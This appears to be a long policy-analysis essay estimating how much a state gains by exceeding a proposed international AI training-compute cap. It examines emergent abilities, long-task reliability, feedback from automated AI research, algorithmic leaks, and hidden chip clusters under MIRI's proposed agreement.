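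Those figures are probably too high for a treaty violation. Greenblatt warns that comparing points within one run can make progress look faster than it is, and the final AlphaGo Zero, a larger model, seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. Few real conflicts are also as evenly matched as a game of Go. A hundredfold gap would be harmless in a contest like noughts and crosses, where any competent player can force a draw, or in one where the weaker model's owner has enough other advantages.

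### The threshold argument, premise by premise

The best case for treating even a small violation as dangerous rests on thresholds. It needs five premises:

1. Some dangerous action fails below a certain level of capability and works above it.
2. That level lies between the best model trained within the cap and the violator's model.
3. Rivals can't reach it by other means, such as a better recipe, better tools or more attempts.
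4. The violator notices the new ability and uses it before rivals catch up or prepare a defence.
5. The action gives the violator an advantage that rivals can't reverse.

If the threshold does not fall within the capability gap between the violator and its rivals, or if rivals can reach it another way, the violation brings at most a lead measured in months or an edge in a contest. The danger also passes if the violator acts too late or if rivals can undo the result.

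The size of the violation mainly affects the chance that the threshold lies in the gap. Suppose, for example, that a threshold is equally likely to lie in each tenfold step between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP. A violator that uses r times a cap of 10^24 FLOP then crosses the threshold with a probability of log10(r) / 4. That is 1% for 1.1 times the cap, 7.5% for twice, 25% for ten times and 50% for a hundred times. With five such independent thresholds, the chance of crossing at least one would be 5% at 1.1 times the cap and 32% at twice the cap.

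Better training recipes carry the same risk. If they make training three times as efficient in a year, every developer at the cap has a 12% chance of crossing a given threshold that year (log10(3) / 4). A violator that doubles its compute gains a smaller chance than that. Anyone who worries about small violations for this reason should worry more about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

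The premise that an action suddenly starts to work resembles a claim about AI models that researchers have disputed since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples, including three-digit arithmetic, which GPT-3 models could hardly do until they reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

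Wei and colleagues' most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether models understand a word's meaning in a sentence. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google later trained PaLM models with about 3 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the larger one scored well above chance without the suggested change. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP lies between the two. But the larger model used more than eight times as much compute, so the jump doesn't show that a doubling would have been enough. Wei and colleagues also note that better data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

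In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) reply that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer counts only if all its tokens are right. When a model's accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 90%, its score on 5-token answers rises from 33% to 59%, and its score on 20-token answers rises from 1% to 12%. The ability to give long answers seems to appear suddenly, although the model's accuracy on each token improved steadily.

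"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When GPT models' arithmetic was scored by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule. Jumps also appeared in image models, which had shown none before, when a success was counted only if the model classified several images in a row correctly.

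The strict rule may often be the right one, because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. Even under that rule, a small violation gains little if Schaeffer and his co-authors are right about what causes the jumps in published scores. If the loss on each token of the answer falls with compute as Hoffmann's formula predicts, doubling the compute raises the score by at most 4 percentage points, whatever the starting score and however long the answer. Ten times the compute adds at most 13 points, and a hundred times adds at most 26. The published jumps look abrupt partly because the charts cover several orders of magnitude of compute.

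Later work has found some real jumps, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The probability of success changed continuously with scale even when individual models jumped, and the split also appeared under continuous measures of loss. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar jumps during training, in models with up to 410 million parameters. These jumps occurred when a model learned the attention patterns a task requires, meaning which earlier parts of the text to draw on.

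Another kind of threshold comes from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, regardless of how its answers are scored. This threshold is real, but it depends on the number of layers rather than on training compute, so a developer could build a deeper, narrower model within the cap.

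Individual skills can appear suddenly even when loss and capability indices improve smoothly. Suppose a model can have or lack each of 1,000 skills, and the skills appear at compute levels spread evenly over ten doublings. Each doubling adds 100 skills, so the average score rises by 10 points. An inspector who saw only the average would see steady improvement, even though each skill appeared all at once. In this example, a violator with twice the compute has a 10% chance of gaining any particular skill, and the average can't show which skills it gained.

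Random starting points also let a developer get around a cap by repeating a run. If one run at the cap has a 20% chance of producing a dangerous skill, two runs have a 36% chance of producing it at least once, and a cap on compute per model allows both. It's unclear whether large models vary as much between runs as these small ones did.

### Why long tasks magnify small differences

A small difference can also matter when a task consists of many steps. For tasks that any single error ruins, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the length at which half of all runs succeed from the accuracy per step, p:

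length = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy, this gives the 69 steps from the earlier example. At 99.3%, it gives 99 steps, or 43% more. On a test of single steps, the two models would score 0.3 percentage points apart, a gap slightly too small to detect reliably with 12,000 questions.

Cutting a model's error rate per step from 1% to 0.7% raises its chance of completing a 300-step operation from 5% to 12%. If errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, this improvement takes ten times the compute. But the time horizons measured within model families grow faster than that. At the measured rates, the same improvement, which is equivalent to a 43% longer horizon, takes only 1.8 to 2.2 times the compute.

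Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, did the first step nearly perfectly. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. The team did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

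The experiments also show that training recipes can matter more than compute. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add at most about six numbers in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Grok 4 only 384, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used several times as much training compute. A rival that obeys the cap could therefore overtake a violator on such tasks by using a better recipe.

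### When errors are neither independent nor fatal

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error causes the whole task to fail. Sinha's team found that errors are not independent. When they inserted wrong totals into a model's record of earlier turns, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

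Models can also notice and repair mistakes. If a model repairs half of its errors, 99% accuracy per step works like 99.5%, and half of all runs last at least 138 steps. The same repair rate makes 99.3% work like 99.65%, and half of all runs last at least 198 steps. The better model still lasts 43% longer, so repair widens the relative gap only if the better model also repairs a larger share of its errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, which suggests that repair is improving, though not that compute is the reason.

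Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a real task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk fits METR's data fairly well. If the risk is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis in which the risk falls as a model gets further into a task.

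*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that METR's curves can't support this conclusion. If some tasks are easier than others, the easy ones make up most of the successes at long lengths, so success rates decline more slowly than a constant risk would predict, even if the risk is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish this effect from a risk that falls within tasks. In METR's data, they gave no clear sign of a falling risk for any model, and for five frontier models in the older data they pointed to a risk that rises at least part of the time. These results rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer data they also depend on how METR obtained the human times.

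Suppose that extra compute cuts the risk of failure by 30% at every point of a task. In these models, the total risk up to time t is proportional to t^k, so the time horizon grows by a factor of (1 / 0.7)^(1/k):

| Risk of failure during a task | k | Longer time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, as Ord now believes | 0.6 | 81% |
| Stays constant | 1 | 43% |
| Rises, at Zhao's median for frontier models in the newer data | 1.9 | 20% |

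The dispute therefore changes the value of a violation by a factor of four. It matters even more for actions that must almost never fail. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ 20-fold on the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time. Nobody can say with confidence how close current models are to a threshold that requires such high reliability.

### What ten times the compute buys beyond expert level

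Benchmarks and human task times become less useful once AI systems match the best human experts. To describe progress beyond that point, Greenblatt estimates that ten times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the recipe) would allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. Each copy would also move up 20-fold in the ranking of a profession, for instance from thousandth best to fiftieth. In the version he prefers, each copy would gain about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within the profession.

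The 1.2 figure comes from several rough comparisons. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on exams such as the LSAT, using perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests, and Greenblatt thinks each step took roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. The correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests two to six standard deviations, and AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work and says its error bars are huge.

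Greenblatt's estimate of copies and speed applies to better algorithms, which can reduce the compute needed to run a model, whereas extra training compute normally increases it. If a violator increases parameters and training tokens by the same factor, the compute needed to run each copy grows with the square root of r, so the same chips can run fewer copies. The table uses Greenblatt's figures for quality and calculates the violator's number of copies from this square-root relationship.

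| Compute relative to the cap | New rank of the thousandth-best expert | Gain in standard deviations | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 880th | 0.05 | 95% |
| 2 | about 400th | 0.36 | 71% |
| 10 | 50th | 1.2 | 32% |
| 100 | 2nd or 3rd | 2.4 | 10% |

By this estimate, a 10% excess in training compute makes almost no difference to an expert-level system, while a hundredfold excess turns a very good specialist into one of the best in the world. The value of that improvement depends on the field. Greenblatt argues that the best AI researchers achieve far more than typical ones, so the returns to greater capability in AI research probably don't shrink immediately, but in other fields they may shrink soon after AI passes the best humans.

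### Copies and use can outweigh quality

One reason to doubt that small capability gaps matter is that a state's power also depends on how much AI work it can do and how well it uses the results. Greenblatt guesses that a company whose AI has fully automated its research could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, the equivalent of a million researchers. A rival with half as many chips would have the equivalent of half a million. Differences of that size already exist. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly three times as much computing hardware as SpaceXAI.

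The extra 10^24 FLOP needed to double a training run at MIRI's cap could instead be used to run a finished model. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 41 billion parameters could generate about 12 trillion tokens, enough for 1.2 million attempts at a task that takes 10 million tokens. In the 300-step example, a rival with 99% accuracy per step needs only 2.6 times as many attempts as one with 99.3% to have the same chance of at least one success.

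A model's strategic value also depends on how widely it is used. A secret violator can't connect its model to many companies and government offices without risking exposure, while a compliant rival can use a slightly weaker one throughout its economy. This part of the case rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it fits the long delays between inventing a technology and using it widely.

Running more copies of a model can substitute for a better model only when someone can recognise a correct result and failed attempts do little harm. When Sinha's team let models answer several times and took the majority answer, the models lasted only slightly longer on the running-sum task. A covert attack may allow only one attempt, because a failure would reveal the attacker. A small advantage is also not much use in such an attack, since few states would gamble on an operation with a 12% chance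 of success. To raise the chance from 5% to 50% on a single attempt, a violator would need 99.77% accuracy per step. Reaching that accuracy would take about 11 to 25 times the compute, based on the slopes measured within model families.

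## Whether a modest lead compounds through automated research

The estimates of the lead so far assume that extra compute only improves one model. But developers also use compute to search for better algorithms, and AI systems now do part of that search. A violator with more compute might therefore find better algorithms too, which would widen its lead. How much the lead widens depends mainly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

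### The research-progress equation

Whitfill and colleagues describe algorithmic progress with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × E^l

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the factor by which a training recipe multiplies compute to give effective compute. Its proportional growth rate is c × E^l / A^b, where c is a constant and E is the compute a developer spends on research, mostly on experiments. The exponent l measures how much extra compute speeds up research. If l is 1, doubling E doubles the growth rate, but l is lower if parallel experiments duplicate each other. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research compute rises.

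Suppose that two programmes start with the same algorithms and share nothing afterwards, and that one always has r times the other's research compute. Solving the equation gives

A^b = starting value + b × c × (sum of E^l over time)

The sum is r^l times as large for the bigger programme. Once both programmes have made enough progress that the starting value hardly matters, the ratio of their efficiencies is r^(l/b). If the bigger programme also trains its models with r times the compute, its lead in effective compute is

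r × r^(l/b) = r^(1 + l/b)

With l/b = 1, a twofold lead in compute becomes a fourfold lead in effective compute and stays there. At the average slope within model families, a fourfold lead is worth 5.5 ECI points, or about five months of recent frontier progress, compared with 2.8 points for a twofold lead. A 10% excess in compute becomes a 21% excess in effective compute.

The extra lead takes time to build. If l and b are both 1, the bigger programme's advantage in efficiency is 2 − 1/G, where G is the factor by which the smaller programme has improved its algorithms since the two separated. The advantage is 1.7-fold when G is 3.5 and 1.9-fold when G is 12.

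A lead can compound this way only if the violator has more compute for research as well as for the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A developer with the same split that secretly doubled the compute for its final run would use 10% more compute in total but have no more for experiments, so its lead would stay at twofold.

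### Estimating the exponent

When research compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth at l/b times that rate. The two growth rates therefore give an estimate of l/b. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.265 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval from 0.667 to 3.614. They also found that OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as time horizons, which doubled about every seven months. That is 1.19 a year in logarithms, so

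l/b ≈ 1.265 / 1.19 ≈ 1.06

Given the interval for efficiency growth alone, l/b could be from 0.56 to 3.0. A twofold lead in compute would then become a 3- to 16-fold lead in effective compute, with a central value of about 4. The calculation also mixes OpenAI's compute with efficiency figures from several developers. Whitfill and colleagues quote a separate l/b estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which is close to the central value for l/b.

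These estimates attribute all algorithmic progress to compute, although companies were also hiring fast. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation, weighting them at about 0.67 and compute at 0.33. With l/b at 0.95, the exponent for compute alone is 0.33 × 0.95 = 0.31. A violator with twice the compute but no more researchers than its rival would have 2.5 times the effective compute (2^1.31), about a quarter more than it would have with the rival's algorithms. A secret programme may find it easier to hide chips than to recruit twice as many good researchers, so this lower figure could be more realistic.

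### When AI systems do the research

The shortage of researchers would matter less if AI systems did the work. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find further improvements. If research effort is proportional to efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to

chips^l × A^(l−b)

Here l refers to research effort in general. The ratio l/b, known as the return to research, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next one, even with a fixed number of chips and no human researchers. Economists call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

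Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with AI researchers who write papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though physical limits would slow progress at some point.

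Progress can be fast even when the return is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI researchers take a month to improve software twofold. At a return of 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. At a return of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

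Forethought estimates the actual return by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimates it cites from Epoch AI are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out new abilities and most improvements after pretraining, so Eth and Davidson guess that the overall return for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, because researchers made all the past discoveries while their compute was growing.

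The return also decides whether a small initial lead grows. Above 1, the developer with the better algorithms improves them faster, so even a brief head start widens. At exactly 1, two developers with equal compute improve at the same percentage rate and the gap between them stays constant. Below 1, the leader slows down sooner than its pursuer, and a head start fades away. A lasting advantage in compute still leaves a gap in that case. For a violator with r times the chips for both training and research, the long-run ratio of effective compute is

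r^(1 / (1 − return))

At a return of 0.5, a twofold advantage in compute grows into a fourfold lead, and at 0.7 it grows into a tenfold one. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still magnify a treaty violation considerably.

### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

Testing ideas in AI research takes compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If it can do so easily, for example because careful researchers need fewer experiments, the condition for accelerating progress is the one above, l > b. If it can't, fixed compute limits research effort, because even a million extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiment results. Progress then accelerates only if ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider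 implausible.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are good substitutes. On this basis, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment now needs more compute than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the frontier model instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all.

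The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's compute contradicts that assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that the version based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

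A compute bottleneck would rule out runaway acceleration, but it would make extra research compute more valuable, since neither people nor AI systems could replace it. The violator's gain would depend on how it used that compute. If it doubled both its model size and its research compute, it could run no more frontier-sized experiments than its rival and would gain no lead in algorithms. If it instead kept its models at the capped size and used all the extra compute for research, it could run twice as many experiments and develop better algorithms.

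Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could get around much of the compute shortage. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts or tools, need little compute to test.

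Small experiments are a poor guide, however, to algorithms that help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while algorithmic efficiency, A, is smaller than training compute, T. Effective compute then equals A × T up to a ceiling of T^2, which only more training compute can raise. A violator with twice its rival's compute could reach four times its rival's ceiling.

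Training time also limits how quickly a lead can compound. If each new AI researcher comes from a training run of several months, each round of improvement takes at least that long. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. With a delay of six months, a violator with a one-year head start could complete at most two rounds before its rival began. Eth and Davidson expect developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, so they think the delay would postpone an acceleration but not prevent it.

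### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in units that a laboratory could measure. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional increase in research effort when a developer's AI systems gain one ECI point;
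- the number of ECI points that come with each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, which they put at 6.5.

The second number would therefore have to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. To estimate it, Cunningham's team compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that is accurate, and the team thinks it is too high, the gain is

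ln(4) / 16 ≈ 9% per ECI point

So the team concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough, but is getting stronger.

The slope of 6.5 comes from a comparison across developers, which probably overstates the effect of compute. The average slope within model families is about 4.0, which raises the threshold to 25% and makes the present loop look even weaker. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the threshold. If recipes become ten times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research inputs only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% with a slope of 6.5, or 12% with a slope of 4.0. An estimate of 9% lies between these two thresholds.

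The estimate is also an average over 16 points. If the whole productivity gain came in the last eight, the figure would be 17% per point, enough to pass the team's threshold. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4% per point.

A loop at this strength would still magnify a violation. Multiplying the 9% estimate by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of 0.56, at which the long-run formula implies that twice the training compute yields nearly five times the effective compute. Using the slope of 4.0 instead gives just under three times. Both figures are derived and assume that the programmes share nothing, and the gap would take years to grow that large. Unlike the first calculation, they don't require the violator to have more research compute, because its better model does better research.

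Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could stall. If AI speeds up only one part of training, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips, the remaining parts soon limit progress. Code that already uses half a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress would come in spurts, and a violator's lead might jump and then stop growing. The acceleration could also be limited to fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics, and have little effect on work that is harder to judge.

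Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the share of research tasks that AI can perform separately from the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. If only the work per chip increases, human researchers become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If only the share of tasks increases, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks. In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1 on both counts.

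Tadepalli finds a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate assumes that how long a task takes a person determines whether AI can do it, and that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an acceleration, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

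### What the laboratories report

Most direct evidence on automated research comes from the companies that do it. Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how particular tasks were rated.

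If AI took over 26% of the work completely and staff spread themselves over the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The share of tasks alone doesn't determine the actual speedup, which could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

Other figures from Anthropic point in the same direction but are also hard to convert into research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in lines of code added per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. According to a 2026 report by the think tank IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open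 problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, and the increase measures how much more OpenAI uses these systems, not how much they help its research. Results on set research tasks are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Their evidence comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models.

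If automation were already speeding up AI progress substantially, capability scores should be rising faster than before. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch's result deserves more weight because it covers many developers and Anthropic has a stake in how its own models score. Automation could still be having an effect, since AI assistance might be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

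### A violator with twice the compute and a one-year start

A simple calculation shows how much the violator's lead depends on the strength of the feedback. It assumes that the violator has twice its rival's chips for both training and research, and automates its research a year earlier. Both start with the same algorithms, nothing leaks, and progress by human researchers is small enough to ignore. Doubling the chips doubles the speed of research (l = 1). The rival's algorithms initially improve at a pace that would double their efficiency in a year, and the violator's initially improve twice as fast. The table shows the ratio of the violator's effective compute to the rival's. In the last column, the rival obtains all of the violator's algorithms at the end of the second year, and the two then continue separately.

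| Feedback | Return to research | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3 years, with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Break-even | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| Strong | 1.25 | 10 | 54 | 2,900 | 40 |

With weak feedback, the effect of the early start fades and the lead settles at a factor of four. At break-even, the violator's algorithms become four times as efficient each year and the rival's twice as efficient, so the lead doubles annually. With strong feedback, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 3.6 years for the violator and 8.2 years for the rival. Real systems would reach some limit first, so the figure of 2,900 mainly shows that the rival has fallen far behind.

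The three returns are all well within the published estimates. Tadepalli's interval for efficiency alone, from 0.45 to 2.52, covers the whole table. A state can't determine from current evidence whether a twofold violation would be worth about 6 ECI points or more than 30 after three years.

Smaller violations follow the same pattern. Under weak feedback, a violator with 10% more compute and no early start would settle at 1.2 times its rival's effective compute. At break-even, it would have 1.35 times as much after three years, and the lead would keep growing by about 7% a year. Under strong feedback, it would reach the point of runaway progress about eight months before its rival (after 6.6 years instead of 7.2). Eight months could be decisive at that stage, but the initial 10% advantage would have been almost impossible to detect by testing.

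An early start is dangerous even without extra compute if the feedback is strong. With equal chips and a return of 1.25, a one-year head start gives a twofold lead when the rival begins and nearly a threefold lead two years later. Under MIRI's proposal, both sides could use the same older models to do research, so a violator would more likely get an early start by breaking the treaty's restrictions on algorithmic research than by training a model above the cap.

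### How leaks close the gap

The leak in the table cuts the violator's lead after three years from 32-fold to 4-fold at break-even, and from 2,900-fold to 40-fold under strong feedback. In the year after the leak, the rival has half as many chips as the violator, so it makes only as much progress as the violator makes in six months. Under strong feedback, that six-month difference is enough to open a large new gap, so a single leak helps the rival only briefly. If the violator's algorithms leaked continuously and without delay, its lead would stay at twofold however strong the feedback is, because only the difference in training compute would remain.

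According to Epoch AI, algorithms can leak through gossip between researchers, staff who change employers, and reconstruction from public information. Even learning that something is possible can help other developers, because they then put more effort into reproducing it. Secrecy would reduce these leaks if a developer were violating a treaty, but a single defector or theft could still transfer years of algorithmic work at once, which is much easier than transferring chips.

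A rival could also catch up without repeating the leader's intermediate steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that self-improving AI could make an American lead over China permanent. Whitfill questions this in a forum post, giving the example of OpenAI using GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor with access to GPT-8 could then use it to build GPT-9 without having built the earlier models. Replies to the post point out that OpenAI could keep its best model for internal use or limit how much outsiders can run it, though someone might still steal the weights. If the leader were secretly violating a treaty, rivals could catch up this way only through theft.

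Stealing algorithms or weights doesn't give a rival more hardware. RAND has modelled competition between two economies with separate gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, because a rival can close one gap while the others persist. In its example, a rival that steals all the leader's technology still has only half as many chips as the leader. Unless the theft continues, the rival falls behind again, and how quickly depends on the return to research.

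## Hidden compute under two proposed agreements

The number of chips a state can hide limits the size of its secret training runs and the speed of its secret research. How much those hidden chips matter depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. Under MIRI's proposal, a few hundred hidden chips are enough for a serious breach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead proposes letting monitored developers keep scaling up, and it expects even a secret project with half a million chips to fall far behind them.

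### MIRI's low cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains the full proposal, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and the cap would need advance approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

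MIRI describes these thresholds as two gambles rather than deriving them from a scaling law. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with algorithms that somebody discovers illegally afterwards. Inspectors would check monitored runs against a list of older, permitted methods, but they would not check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

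Since nobody knows what level is dangerous, MIRI prefers to risk setting the cap too low rather than too high. It also worries that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research on their own. If such systems spread widely, a ban on research would become much harder to verify.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

MIRI acknowledges that large covert clusters would remain a problem. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If a state hid 10,000 of them and ran them for 90 days at 40% of that peak, it would reach

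10,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The run would pass MIRI's cap on the third day and end up using 31 times the compute the cap allows. At the average slope within model families, the model would be about 14 ECI points ahead of one trained at the cap with the same recipe, or roughly a year of recent frontier progress. The chips would compute faster with an 8-bit number format. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the cap, which implies almost 10^15 FLOP per second from each chip after all losses. That is about half of an H100's 8-bit peak, and Scher and colleagues assume the same format and utilisation in their cost estimates. At this speed, the hidden cluster would use nearly 80 times the compute the cap allows.

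At the price Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million, which a state could afford. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China past export controls in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggled chips may still end up in data centres that inspectors know about, so the estimate is evidence of how many chips can leave the official records, but not of how many a state could hide under a treaty.

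The hidden run looks much smaller when compared with models from before the ban. It would use about half the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and 6% of what it estimates for Grok 4. With Grok 4's recipe, the hidden model would score about 11 ECI points below Grok 4. The violator could close that gap by running the cluster for four years, or by finding a recipe 16 times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI cites, such a recipe is about two and a half years away, or longer if MIRI's restrictions on research are effective.

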